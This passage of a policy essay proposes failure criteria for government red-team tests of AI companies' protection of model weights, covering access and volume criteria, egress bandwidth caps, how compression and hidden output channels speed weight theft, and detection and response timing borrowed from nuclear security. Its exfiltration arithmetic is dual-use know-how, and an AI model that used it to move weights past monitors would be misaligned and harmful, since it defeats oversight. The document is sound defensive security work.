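"Reaching the weights" is too vague for a failure criterion. The Department of Energy's technical standard *Protection Program Defensive Planning For Fixed Facilities* (2012) distinguishes between two kinds of guard mission. In a "denial of access" mission, guards must neutralise attackers before they reach the material. In a "denial of task" mission, guards must prevent attackers from completing particular tasks, so the attackers might reach the material and still lose. For an AI company, the corresponding question is whether attackers win by taking over the server that holds the weights or only by reading the weights on it.

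An administrator of an ordinary server can usually read the weights, because they are in plaintext in the memory of the running program. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this, since even an administrator should not be able to look inside the protected part of the processor. RAND also proposed new hardware modelled on the hardware security module, a device that performs operations with a secret key but never releases it. The AI equivalent would answer queries without ever releasing the weights.

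If this hardware works, a test team could control the server and run the model at will but still be unable to read any of its parameters. The company would then fail a test that defined failure as the team taking over the server, even though its defence had worked, but would pass one that defined failure as the team reading the weights in plaintext. Protected hardware is therefore a good objection to the looser criterion but not to the narrower one, which also gives companies a reason to install the hardware.

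The company would still have to show that the hardware works. RAND's doubts about confidential computing date from mid-2024, so organisers should examine the company's particular system instead of relying on those doubts or on the manufacturer's claims. They should also examine the system that gives protected processors their keys, because attackers who can pass off their own machine as an approved one may receive a key without breaking the chip.

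An attacker may therefore end up in any of these positions:

| What the attackers have | What they can do | What the company can do about it | Failure under the access criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read access to plaintext weights | Copy the weights and try to send them out | Cut off access, but not recall any copy that has left | Yes |
| An interface that returns only the model's answers | Use the model while the access lasts | Cut off access, though the attackers keep the answers | No |
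| Control of a server with protected hardware | Run or stop the model, and look for flaws in the hardware | Cut off access and rebuild the server | No, unless they get plaintext |
| An encrypted copy without its key | Store it and look for the key | Destroy every copy of the old key | No |

Running the model without permission can do serious harm, especially if the attackers have found an internal version without the usual safeguards. But this harm depends on continued access, unlike the harm from a stolen copy. The attackers could also use the model's answers to train an imitation. RAND points out that reproducing a model's weights this way still requires computing power, data and methods that someone who steals the file doesn't need. Organisers should record unauthorised use as a serious finding, but reserve failure for attacks that reach the weights in plaintext.

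The last row shows why the test plan has to mention keys. Attackers can't use an encrypted file without the key, but they can keep the file for years and decrypt it as soon as they obtain the key.

### Target sets for four copies

Target sets handle this kind of dependence well. Suppose a company has three plaintext replicas of its best model on different servers, and one encrypted backup with its key in a separate system. Then

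$$\text{theft} = R_1 \lor R_2 \lor R_3 \lor (B \land K)$$

where the three Rs are the replicas, B is the backup and K is its key. There are four target sets: each replica alone, and the backup together with its key.

The organisers also have to define when each item counts as lost. A replica is lost when the test team can read it, and the backup is lost when the team has a copy of the encrypted file. The key is lost when the team has it, or when the team can get the company's own system to decrypt the backup, since the team then no longer needs to take the key.

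A rough calculation shows how much the plaintext replicas matter. Assume that each of the five items has a 5% chance of falling to a particular attacker, and that these chances are independent. The probability that the attacker completes at least one set is

$$1 - (1-0.05)^3 \times (1-0.05^2) \approx 14.5\%$$

Nearly all of this comes from the replicas. The attacker gets both the backup and its key only 0.25% of the time. If the company deletes one replica, the total drops to about 10.0%. If it instead encrypts that replica and stores the new key separately, the total drops to about 10.2%, so encryption lowers the total almost as much as deletion and lets the company keep its spare copy. The 5% is made up, but the arithmetic supports RAND's advice to gather all copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems.

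The calculation generously assumes that the backup and the key are lost independently. If the same administrator account can fetch both, anyone who steals that account can take both. The chance of losing the pair is then close to 5%, twenty times the calculated figure. Organisers should therefore ask which accounts can open each item before they accept a company's claim that two members of a set are separate.

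Attackers can also collect the members of a set at different times. The Department of Energy calls the nuclear version of this problem "roll-up" and considers whether thieves could gather several smaller amounts of material in one place to make up a more dangerous quantity. Nuclear thieves have to do that physically, with guards around, but a data thief can steal the backup this year, find the key next year and combine them anywhere. If a test team takes the backup in one exercise, the organisers should count it as already lost in the next, unless the company has since replaced the key and destroyed the old one.

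The test team has to prove that it can read a replica, preferably without taking real weights out of the company. For example, the organisers can pick a hundred random positions in the file and ask the team for the numbers stored there, which exposes only a hundred parameters out of a trillion. A team that can read the whole file can answer easily, but it would have practically no chance of getting all hundred right by guessing.

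### The verdict on the invented exercise

Under this criterion the company in the invented exercise fails on day 9, however well it protected its other copies.

The company may have already failed on day 6, when the team had administrator credentials that might have allowed it to read the weights. The organisers need to decide beforehand whether the ability to read the weights is enough or whether the team has to demonstrate it. Requiring a demonstration is safer, because permissions on paper often differ from what people can do on a system, and the company is less likely to dispute a list of correct values from the weights. The altered checkpoint on day 8 belongs under a separate tampering criterion, since an attacker can change a file without being able to read it.

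Nothing the defenders did after day 9 affects the result. They would have failed whether they had cut the link after ten minutes or never noticed the transfer. This is the criterion's main drawback, because a company with slow, well-tested outbound links and an alert security team could fairly complain about being treated like one with neither.

The company in the log has weaker grounds for complaint, because its network let an intruder send out data for ten hours before an alarm went off. Its defence against exfiltration was hardly strong enough to make up for losing control of the weights. The organisers know this only because they let the exercise continue after the company had failed. If they had stopped it on day 9, they would have had a clear verdict but would not have known how long the defenders would take to notice the transfer.

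## Failure when a set volume of data leaves

Under a volume criterion, the defence fails if at least V bytes of the weights, or of a file standing in for them, cross a stated boundary. An access criterion, by contrast, does not cover anything that happens after the attacker reads the weights. In the invented exercise, 0.72 TB got out before the defenders cut the link, so the company's result depends on the V that the organisers wrote down beforehand. The obvious value, 2 TB, the size of the whole file, is far too lenient.

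The choice of boundary matters as much as the volume limit. If organisers draw the boundary around the whole company, the test team can move the weights from a closely watched cluster to an ordinary office server without any of that data being counted. The same move counts in full if the boundary is around the cluster, even though the file is still on company premises. The cluster is usually the better choice, because an attacker who has got the file onto the office server is already past the slow, monitored link and can send it out as fast as the office connection allows.

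### Why size helps the defender

The time a transfer takes follows from the volume and the speed of the link:

$$\text{time in seconds} = \frac{\text{bytes} \times 8}{\text{rate in bits per second}}$$

For the invented company's 2 TB at 100 Mbit/s, that gives 160,000 seconds, or 44.4 hours. Slower links stretch the theft from hours to months:

| Volume | At 100 Mbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
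|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB | 44.4 hours | 18.5 days | 185 days |
| 0.5 TB | 11.1 hours | 4.6 days | 46 days |

Most secrets are much smaller than model weights. At 1 Mbit/s an attacker can steal 100 megabytes of source code in 13 minutes, so a speed limit does little to protect it. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed using this difference in size by capping the total amount of data that a company's inference servers, the machines that run the model for customers, can send out. Even an attacker in full control of those servers could not then send the weights out over the network.

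At least two developers say they restrict outbound traffic. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit outbound traffic, around the systems that hold its weights. The company expects the limits to become low enough that stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for someone who had otherwise taken over much of its network. The announcement gives no rate. In a longer report on the same safeguards, Anthropic calls the control experimental and adds that it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. It also reports that setting limits had the side benefit of forcing the company to find out what data was leaving its systems.

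OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that models run in isolated environments "with restricted egress by default", and that staff who access unreleased weights through an interface are rate-limited. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* earlier listed outbound restrictions among OpenAI's protections for unreleased weights. "Restricted" could mean a short list of permitted destinations with no cap on volume, so organisers should ask each company for its volume limit and have the test team try to exceed it.

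### The traffic that has to get out

A cap on outgoing data has to leave room for customer traffic. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, which is 3 TB a day, or about 278 Mbit/s. An attacker who could use all of that traffic would get a 2 TB file out in 16 hours. But customers would notice if they all received gibberish, and Greenblatt expects that an attacker could use only a small part of the traffic without spoiling the answers.

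Companies can lower the cap by compressing the model's answers. Greenblatt imagined a future model with 100 TB of weights writing a short book for every person on earth, a total of about 800 trillion tokens. If the company could compress the output to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth the size of the weights. But in an experiment that Fabien Roger ran for the post, compression got below 1 bit per token and seemed unlikely to reach 0.1 without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up 100 TB, as much as the weights themselves, so a strict cap may depend on compressing the output a further tenfold.

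Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to break physical security. He thought it about 60% likely that the limits would at least be a useful line of defence. He later became somewhat less hopeful because developers had moved towards smaller models, which take less time to steal.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at Anthropic, have since compressed answers further in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. Having a model rewrite its answers more concisely before compressing them reduced them to about 3% of their original size. They also had a small model ask a large one ten yes-or-no questions, so that only 10 bits had to leave the protected system. On harder benchmarks, this closed 7% to 38% of the gap between the two models. Most customers would lose a lot of quality this way, and the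 researchers did not test open-ended writing, so an ordinary public service will probably still need a fairly generous cap.

A company can also limit how much stolen data an attacker can hide in its model's answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, calculated that, with their checks in place on a 30-billion-parameter model, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the information in its answers without being flagged. For a 1 TB model and 1,000 GB of traffic a day, that would extend the theft from about one day to more than 200. The calculation covers only theft through the model's answers and assumes that the attacker has not compromised the checking system or its logs. It also assumes that the weights cannot be compressed. At 5 GB a day, stealing a usable copy compressed to 0.5 TB would take about 100 days.

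### Why V has to be smaller than the file

Much of a weight file is precision the model doesn't need. Brown and colleagues, citing RAND, note that companies commonly serve models at half or a quarter of their original size. A quarter of the invented company's 2 TB is 0.5 TB, or 4 bits per parameter. A thief may not need the skill to make such a copy, because the company may already have made one for its own servers.

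A thief can also compress the weights further than the company would, because the company needs a small copy that runs quickly and well, while a thief can spend computing time repairing a damaged one. Brown and colleagues tested how much difference this makes. They assumed that attackers had taken over a server and could read plaintext weights, which would already be a failure under an access criterion. The researchers compressed two small open-weight models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, then restored them with brief further training. For the smaller model, this took 1 billion tokens of text, around 0.01% of its original training data.

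The table gives their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25. The reductions are relative to 16 bits per parameter.

| Model | Bits kept per parameter | Reduction in size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 |
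| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 |

Models with random weights scored no better than guessing (25.6 and 27.4) after the same further training. The compressed copies' ability therefore came from the original models, not from that training.

The researchers say that attackers could compress weights 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". Their exam results support about 14 times, and only for the smaller model. The exam may understate the damage even to that model, because its average error in predicting ordinary web text also rose from 3.28 to 3.69. The 7-billion-parameter model lost more than nine points on the exam when compressed only 7 times. But it had a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison doesn't show whether larger models are harder to compress or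 just need more repair.

The largest figure, 160 times for Llama-3-70B, comes from comparing the compressed weights with the originals. The researchers did not run full evaluations of that model, so the study doesn't show how well it would have worked. They think the figure suggests that larger models compress better. If they are right, companies with trillion-parameter models are in a worse position. This line of research isn't new to attackers, since *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, an earlier workshop version by Brown and Mazeika, had reported reductions of up to 16 times.

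Brown and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to steal the weights from a service like GPT-4's. They assumed that the model had 1.8 trillion parameters and that attackers controlled up to 200,000 customer accounts and could hide weights in a tenth of the data in each answer. Extracting the full file through text would take 6,000 days, and a copy 32 times smaller would take about 188 days. If each account also received one image a day, the full file would take 118 days and the smaller copy less than four.

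A 32-fold reduction is slightly more than the strongest compression in the exam results, which lowered the smaller model's score by eight points, so the shortest times apply to a noticeably worse model. In the estimate, images helped the thief more than compression did, because they increased the traffic 51-fold. The researchers suggest physically separating the servers that hold a language model from those that send finished images and sound, so that the language model needs only a slow link.

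The study also tested ways of making the weights harder to steal or easier to trace. Training a model to resist compression raised the thief's cost by 3% to 10%, though the measurements were noisy. Periodically rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, was not enough on its own because an attacker could largely undo the rearrangement. Watermarking worked better: the researchers hid a code in one layer of a model to identify when and where the copy was made, and could still read it after further training. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

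None of these defences justifies setting V at the full size of the file. A 10% gain from compression resistance would raise V only from 0.5 TB to 0.55 TB, and a watermark helps a company trace a copy after it has been stolen.

### What a partial copy is worth

Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. This is reasonable if the thief has the first third of the parameters at full precision, because a model's answers depend on all its layers and most of them would be missing. But the same number of bytes could hold every parameter at a third of the precision, which may be a working model. The 0.72 TB that left the invented company is enough to store each of its model's trillion parameters at 5.76 bits, which is more than Brown and colleagues kept at any compression level in their exam results.

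A percentage of the file is therefore a poor measure of the loss. Organisers should set V in bytes and count all the bytes that could have carried weights, even if the test team sent the weights in an inefficient form.

A thief can also collect a full-precision file over several attempts, but only until the company replaces the model with a retrained one, because the new parameters will not match the old ones. If organisers test the same model twice, they should add the volumes taken in both exercises, counting any piece taken both times only once.

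Rinberg and colleagues point out that if a leak takes months or years, the stolen model may no longer be worth having by the time the copy is complete. A volume criterion therefore needs a time period, such as 0.5 TB within one year. The right period depends on why the government cares about the theft. A competitor may lose interest in an old model within a year, but a model that can help someone build a weapon remains dangerous for as long as that weapon is a threat.

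### Setting V for a particular model

V should be the size of the smallest copy a thief could use, so someone has to define "use". Brown and colleagues offer a workable definition in their formal description of the attack. The thief succeeds if the restored model reaches a set level of performance and the whole effort takes less than a set fraction of the computing power needed to train the original.

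V depends heavily on how much performance a copy can lose and still count as usable. If organisers allow a loss of no more than two points on the exam, the study's Qwen2-1.5B is usable at 1.15 bits per parameter, and none of the compressed copies of Qwen2-7B qualifies. If they allow a loss of ten points, the smaller model is usable at 0.58 bits and the larger at 2.26. For a model with a trillion parameters, 0.58 bits would give a V of about 73 GB, and 2.26 bits would give about 283 GB. Both models in the study are far smaller than the ones a government would want to protect, so organisers need measurements on the company's own model instead of these numbers.

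The company has an incentive to find that its model compresses badly, since that would raise V and make the test easier to pass. Independent evaluators could measure the compressed size on the company's machines, so that the weights don't have to leave. Organisers should then set V somewhat below the measured size, because methods of repairing a damaged copy may improve after the theft, and a thief who stores a copy that barely works today can try again when they do.

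### Scoring the invented exercise

The same 0.72 TB gives different verdicts depending on V:

| V | Bits per parameter | When the transfer reaches V | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB | 16 | After 44.4 hours, so never | Pass |
| 1 TB | 8 | After 22.2 hours, so never | Pass |
| 0.5 TB | 4 | After 11.1 hours | Fail |
| 0.14 TB | 1.15 | After about 3 hours | Fail |

The company passes if the limit is the full 2 TB, because it lost only 36% of the file. If a usable copy fits in 0.5 TB, the company fails, because its losses reached that amount 67 minutes after the alarm.

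A real attacker would have made a smaller copy of the model first, and the link would have carried all of it. This weakens any objection that the test team sent uncompressed pieces and that nobody could have run the model from the 36% that arrived. The company could better argue that making a smaller copy takes computing work on its own machines, which the defenders might have noticed. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave this out. Organisers can meet the objection by having the team run a comparable amount of work on the company's servers before the transfer starts, and passing the company if the defenders catch it.

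A slower leak could change the result even if the defences stayed the same. If the team had sent the data at 1 Mbit/s (10.8 GB a day) from day 9, it would have needed about 46 days to send 0.5 TB and about 185 days to send 2 TB. With V at 0.5 TB, the defences would pass an exercise that ended on day 30, with 227 GB sent, but fail one that ended on day 60, with 551 GB sent.

Governments can't run every exercise for half a year, so organisers may prefer to set a rate. They could fail the defence if the team sustains, without being noticed, a rate that would move V in the time available to the attacker. An OC4 operation lasts a year on RAND's scale, and 1 Mbit/s moves 3.9 TB in a year. To keep a one-year leak below 0.5 TB, a company would have to limit it to about 127 kbit/s.

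Extending a short test to a full year requires a guess about how long the leak would have gone unnoticed. If the defenders have a 2% chance of finding it on any given day, the team has a 75% chance of going undetected for a two-week exercise, but only a 39% chance for 46 days and a 2% chance for 185. Brown and colleagues assumed a daily chance of only 0.1%, which they describe as highly dependent on the situation. At that rate, a leak would go undetected for 185 days about 83% of the time. Organisers who extend a short test in this way should therefore publish the daily chance they assumed.

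### What a surrogate file can stand for

A surrogate file works well for testing defences that depend on the size of the weights. A speed limit slows 2 TB of random numbers as much as 2 TB of parameters, and a meter that cuts the connection at a fixed total stops both at the same point. If the file is harmless, the team can send it all the way to an outside server, and the organisers can see what the defence does without risking the real model.

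A surrogate file is a less reliable test of defences that examine content. Software that looks for data resembling weights might let a file of random numbers through but stop a real model. It might also detect the surrogate by its marking but miss real weights, which would not be marked. The weights of a published open-weight model make a more realistic surrogate, provided that the defenders don't know which model the organisers have chosen.

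Random data also doesn't compress, so a team with a random 2 TB surrogate cannot imitate a thief who makes a smaller copy of the model. The simplest remedy is to match the surrogate's size to V rather than to the model. With a 0.5 TB surrogate, the hypothetical team would have had the complete file on its own server after 11.1 hours, and nobody would have had to argue about how useful the pieces were.

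The surrogate also has to sit behind the same protections as the weights. If the organisers leave it in an ordinary folder, the team can steal it without getting past those protections. In the invented exercise, the team read plaintext weights before it sent the surrogate, so it was already in a position to steal the real file when the transfer began.

Organisers can measure how much of the surrogate arrived by dividing it into numbered pieces, recording a hash for each and checking the pieces on the receiving server. This count excludes padding and repeat transmissions, which a meter on the outgoing link would include. The meter is still useful if the defenders claim to have blocked part of the transfer.

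### Drives and insiders

*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* describes two ways for weights to leave a data centre: over its internet connection, or physically, for example on a hard drive carried out of the front door. A criterion that counts only network traffic misses the second. At 500 megabytes a second, a thief could copy 2 TB to a portable drive in 67 minutes and carry it out without sending anything over the network.

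Research on outbound traffic mostly leaves out data carried away on physical devices. Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot use a USB drive, and Rinberg and colleagues exclude the theft of servers and storage devices. Greenblatt lists drilling through the walls and having staff smuggle out storage among the attacks that would remain, but thinks that forcing attackers to rely on such methods would be a big win. He is probably right about distant attackers, who would have to send someone to the building, but that obstacle doesn't apply to employees, who are already inside.

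Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025 illustrate the gap. The company considered office break-ins and the coercion of staff, and it requires a second person to approve any access to the weights. But the standard does not cover "sophisticated" insiders, who are the people best placed to copy the weights onto a drive. Anthropic defines them as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access.

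Organisers can close most of this gap by ruling that the defence fails if V bytes leave by any route. Data on a drive would count as having left once the drive had passed the last guard who could have stopped it. To test this, a team member with an employee's badge could try to carry a drive containing the surrogate out past the guards.

The count also has to be a total across all people and machines. Ten employees who each take 50 GB have together removed 0.5 TB. In the fast attack that Rinberg and colleagues describe, 10,000 servers could each leak a ten-thousandth of the file. Under separate limits for each person or server, neither case would count as a failure. If an exercise leaves out physical routes because of cost or safety, the testers should state that the verdict applies only to the network.

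## Time to detection and containment

At a given transfer speed, the amount of data stolen depends on how quickly the defenders notice and stop the theft. Organisers could therefore set a limit in hours instead of bytes, for example by failing any company that takes more than a day to find the intruder. Nuclear security engineers have long measured defences by time, but they compare the time defenders need to stop an attacker with the time the attacker still needs to finish, rather than using a fixed number of hours.

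### Detection that leaves time to respond

Under the principle of timely detection, an alarm counts only if it leaves defenders enough time to respond before the attacker finishes. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Matter, 2007), part of a Sandia National Laboratories training course, calls a protection system without timely detection ineffective.

Training slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) apply the principle to a thief inside a building. The guards need 100 seconds to respond. The thief has to undo the tie-downs that hold the target (60 seconds), leave through an emergency exit (10), cross to the fence (30) and climb over it (10), which takes 110 seconds in all. An alarm when the thief starts on the tie-downs gives the guards 10 seconds to spare. An alarm at the emergency exit comes too late, because the thief will be over the fence in 50 seconds.

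The defenders in the invented exercise took 6 hours from the alarm to cutting the link. Their deadline for noticing the transfer is

$$\text{latest useful alarm} = \text{transfer time} - \text{response time}$$

The critical detection point is the last moment at which detection still leaves the defenders enough time to stop the attack. Exfiltrating the full 2 TB file takes 44.4 hours and the defenders need six hours to respond, so they have to detect the attack by hour 38.4. A copy a quarter of the size takes 11.1 hours, which moves the deadline to hour 5.1. Their alarm sounded at hour 10, more than a day early for the full file but almost five hours late for the smaller copy.

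An alarm counts as a detection only once someone has assessed it correctly. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025) therefore calculates the chance of detection by multiplying the chance that a sensor goes off by the chance that someone assesses the alarm correctly. If the sensor catches 90% of thefts and the staff dismiss a third of the real alarms, the chance of detection is 60%. Computer networks have the same weakness. In many of the break-ins covered by Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), the evidence was in the logs, but the defenders had to piece it together from unconnected systems during the attack.

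Organisers have to decide whether detection occurs when the alarm sounds or when an analyst confirms it. Either works if they measure response time from the same moment. If an alarm sounds at hour 10, an analyst confirms it at hour 13 and the defenders cut the link at hour 16, the company can't claim that it detected the theft at hour 10 and responded in three hours.

### Interruption and neutralization

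Sandia's method gives a defence two probabilities. The probability of interruption, P<sub>I</sub>, is the chance that the defenders detect the attack while they still have time to respond. The probability of neutralization, P<sub>N</sub>, is the chance that defenders who respond in time then stop the attackers for good. System effectiveness is the product of the two:

$$P_E = P_I \times P_N$$

*EASI Model*, an appendix to Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, shows how to calculate the first probability. For a single sensor,

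$$P_I = P(D) \times P(C) \times P(R \mid A)$$

where P(D) is the chance that the sensor detects the attacker, P(C) the chance that the alarm reaches the response force, and P(R | A) the chance that the force, once alerted, arrives in time. The method dates from the 1970s, and Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, pointed out that it could run on a programmable pocket calculator. Garcia puts little weight on deterrence. According to Purvis (2013), in *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, she wants detection to be likely enough, and the attacker's delay long enough, for the defenders to respond.

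If the defenders have several chances to notice the attackers, P<sub>I</sub> is the chance that they notice them at least once by the critical detection point. The percentages below are made up, and the times come from the invented exercise.

| What the defenders could notice | Chance that they do | Time left for the 2 TB file | Time left for a 0.5 TB copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foothold, day 0 | 20% | Over 9 days | Over 9 days |
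| The theft of administrator credentials, day 6 | 30% | Over 3 days | Over 3 days |
| The reading of the weights, day 9 | 25% | 44.4 hours | 11.1 hours |
| The transfer, 10 hours in | 90% | 34.4 hours | 1.1 hours |

With a 6-hour response, all four chances count for the full file. If they are independent, the probability of interruption is

$$1 - 0.80 \times 0.70 \times 0.75 \times 0.10 = 95.8\%$$

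For the small copy, the last row comes too late and drops out of the product, which leaves

$$1 - 0.80 \times 0.70 \times 0.75 = 58\%$$

If defenders who respond in time have an 80% chance of stopping the theft, system effectiveness is about 77% for the full file and 46% for the small copy, where the company's best alarm has no effect.

These calculations assume that the response takes exactly 6 hours, but the full EASI model allows the times to vary along a bell curve. Suppose the response takes 6 hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour. An alarm at hour 5 comes just before the deadline for the small copy, but it gives the defenders only about a 54% chance of cutting the link in time. For a 95% chance, the alarm would have to sound by about hour 3.5.

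Response time probably also depends on the time of day. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), which covers 661 incidents handled by the security company, reports that 79% of data thefts happened outside the victim's business hours. A transfer that starts on a Tuesday morning tests only the day shift's response, so organisers should start at least some transfers at night or on a weekend.

Matter defines the whole system's effectiveness as the lowest effectiveness on any of the attacker's paths. This standard is hard for an AI company to meet, because an employee who is allowed to read the weights skips the first three rows of the table and could copy the 2 TB file to a portable drive in little more than an hour. The company's 6-hour response is far too slow to stop that. Unless guards search people at the exit or something stops the copying automatically, effectiveness on this path is close to zero,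 and so is the company's overall score, however good its network alarms are.

Matter's course materials call modelling the two probabilities separately and then multiplying them a "now-discredited" practice, and use it only because the proper method takes too long to teach. The proper method is to work out a detailed scenario and simulate the whole attack. One problem with multiplying is that the two probabilities affect each other. Defenders with thirty hours to spare can look for every account the attackers have taken over, while defenders with ten minutes can do little more than disconnect a cable. A mock attack avoids this problem by running the whole sequence, but it produces a single outcome instead of a probability.

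Neutralisation is also harder to recognise on a network. Guards at a nuclear site have neutralised attackers when they have killed them, captured them or driven them off. Network defenders can only shut attackers out, and may not know whether they have succeeded. In the invented exercise, the defenders cut the link, but the log does not show that they also revoked the team's administrator credentials. If they didn't, the team could start again from another server. Organisers should count an attack as contained only when the defenders have stopped the transfer and removed the team's access. They can check this by giving the team several more days to try to resume the attack.

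### Four ways to measure the time

Incident responders use several measures that are easy to confuse, partly because each starts at a different point. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) defines breakout time as the time between an attacker's first access and their move to another system. The table gives the value of each measure for the invented exercise.

| Measure | Starts when | Ends when | Invented exercise |
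|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | The transfer begins | The defenders notice it | 10 hours |
| Time to contain | The defenders notice the theft | They have cut off the intruder's access and data transfer | 6 hours, if cutting the link was enough |
| Dwell time | The attacker first gets in | The defenders notice the intrusion | About nine and a half days |
| Breakout time | The attacker first gets in | The attacker moves to a second system | Not recorded |

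Some people measure time to detect from the first break-in, which makes it the same as dwell time. Because starting points vary, a company could truthfully report that it found the team after 10 hours or after nine days. Organisers therefore have to fix the starting point in the test plan.

### What incident responders have measured

In 2025, criminals who broke into a network took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system to another (the "breakout time"), according to CrowdStrike. The fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attacker began to extract data within four minutes of first access.

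CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which covers attacks up to June 2026, describes a criminal group that telephones employees, tricks them into giving up their accounts and takes whatever those accounts can open. In one case the group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. Breakout time doesn't measure this kind of theft because the attackers don't need to move to a second machine. An attacker who took over the account of a researcher with access to the weights wouldn't need to either.

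KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) reports that the fastest quarter of intrusions took 72 minutes from first access to data theft, down from 285 minutes a year earlier. Sophos reports a much longer time, about 79 hours from the start of an attack to data theft, but its figure covers its whole sample rather than only the fastest attacks.

Sophos's figures are more useful for the end of the attack. Victims detected the attack 1.87 hours after the data left, and median dwell time was three days. The previous year's report (Sophos, 2025) gave a median of 2.7 hours from theft to detection for three types of attack. If the invented company had noticed its transfer after 1.87 hours and then taken its usual 6 hours to respond, it would have lost about 354 GB of the 0.5 TB, and the thief would not have had a complete copy.

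That comparison probably makes the defenders look better than they should. Sophos's cases include many ransomware attacks, in which criminals often steal files and then lock the originals, which is hard for the victim to miss. Criminals who want a ransom also have to contact the victim. In 44% of the ransomware cases in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the victim learned of the attack from the attackers. Someone who steals weights to use them has no reason to tell the victim.

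Espionage is a closer match for weight theft than intrusions in general. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days across all its 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before, but for 122 days in espionage cases. Intrusions that used the BRICKSTORM backdoor went undetected for 393 days on average. A spy who could send data for the whole 122 days would need only about 0.38 Mbit/s to take 0.5 TB. Finding the weights would take some of that time, so a real spy would need a somewhat faster link, though one still slow by office standards.

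These reports mostly show how soon attackers start taking data and how long they stay. None measures how long it takes to steal terabytes. Transferring the file may take up most of the time needed to steal model weights, so a breakout time of 27 seconds is less alarming for an AI company with a slow outbound link than for a firm whose secrets are small enough to email.

The companies that compile these figures also sell detection and response services, and their cases come largely from their own customers. Sophos reports a median dwell time of two days among customers it monitors continuously, against five days among those who call it in for an investigation. The gap may well reflect better monitoring, but publishing it also promotes Sophos's monitoring service. Changes in what a vendor sells can also shift the figures. Sophos suspects that a fourfold rise in one kind of email fraud came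 from its decision to offer investigations by the hour. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees made up 84% of its cases, and they are poor stand-ins for a leading AI company. The figures also exclude intrusions that were never detected. A government could use these reports to choose realistic speeds for its mock attacker, but it shouldn't use an industry median as a pass mark.

### Averages and thefts that nobody notices

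Mandiant's median of 14 days combines two groups of attackers and doesn't describe either one well. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that criminal groups now aim for immediate impact, while spies and insiders aim to stay hidden. The median could fall because criminals became easier to detect, even if spies got better at hiding and weight theft became harder to detect.

A company's average detection time can hide a missed deadline. Suppose two companies each face four mock thefts of a 0.5 TB copy of the model weights, with a deadline of 5.1 hours. One notices after 1, 1, 1 and 17 hours, and the other after 5 hours every time. Both average 5 hours, but only the first company loses the file, in one of its four tests. Organisers should report how many thefts the defenders caught before the deadline, and list the individual times.

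A theft that the defenders never notice has no detection time. Suppose organisers run five slow leaks for 14 days each, and the defenders find three, on days 1, 2 and 3, but miss the other two.

- If the organisers leave out the missed leaks, the average is 2 days, and the company benefits from having missed them.
- If they enter the missed leaks as 14 days, the average is 6.8 days, which is still too low, because 14 days is only the least those leaks could have lasted.
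- If they assume that the chance of discovery is the same every day, they can divide the total time of all five leaks (34 days) by the three discoveries, which gives an average of about 11.3 days.

Statisticians call the missed leaks censored observations. The third method handles them properly only if its assumption of a constant daily chance of detection is realistic. It may not be, because a leak that has escaped every automatic alarm for two weeks may go on escaping them.

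For a pass-fail decision, the organisers need to know only whether the deadline fell within the test. If it did and the defenders noticed nothing, they failed. At 1 Mbit/s, though, a 0.5 TB copy takes 46 days, so defenders who have not noticed the leak by day 14 have not yet failed. The organisers should record that result as indeterminate, or let the leak run after the rest of the exercise has ended. Letting it run takes little extra effort, because a harmless file can keep leaking without a team of hackers watching it. The defenders must not learn that the exercise is over until the leak has finished, since finding a leak after being told to look does not count as detecting it.

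Defenders can also detect more by accepting more false alarms. A company that expects an exercise in March may cut its network links at every unusual reading that month, which it would never do in a normal month with customers to serve. Organisers should keep the dates secret from the people on watch and count how often the defenders respond to false alarms.

### Why a limit in hours needs a transfer rate

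The deadline for noticing a theft depends heavily on the speed of the link. The table assumes a 6-hour response throughout.

| Link speed | Latest useful alarm, 0.5 TB copy | Latest useful alarm, 2 TB file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | None, since the transfer takes 1.1 hours | None, since the transfer takes 4.4 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | Hour 5.1 | Hour 38.4 |
| 10 Mbit/s | Hour 105 (day 4) | Hour 438 (day 18) |
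| 1 Mbit/s | About 46 days | About 185 days |

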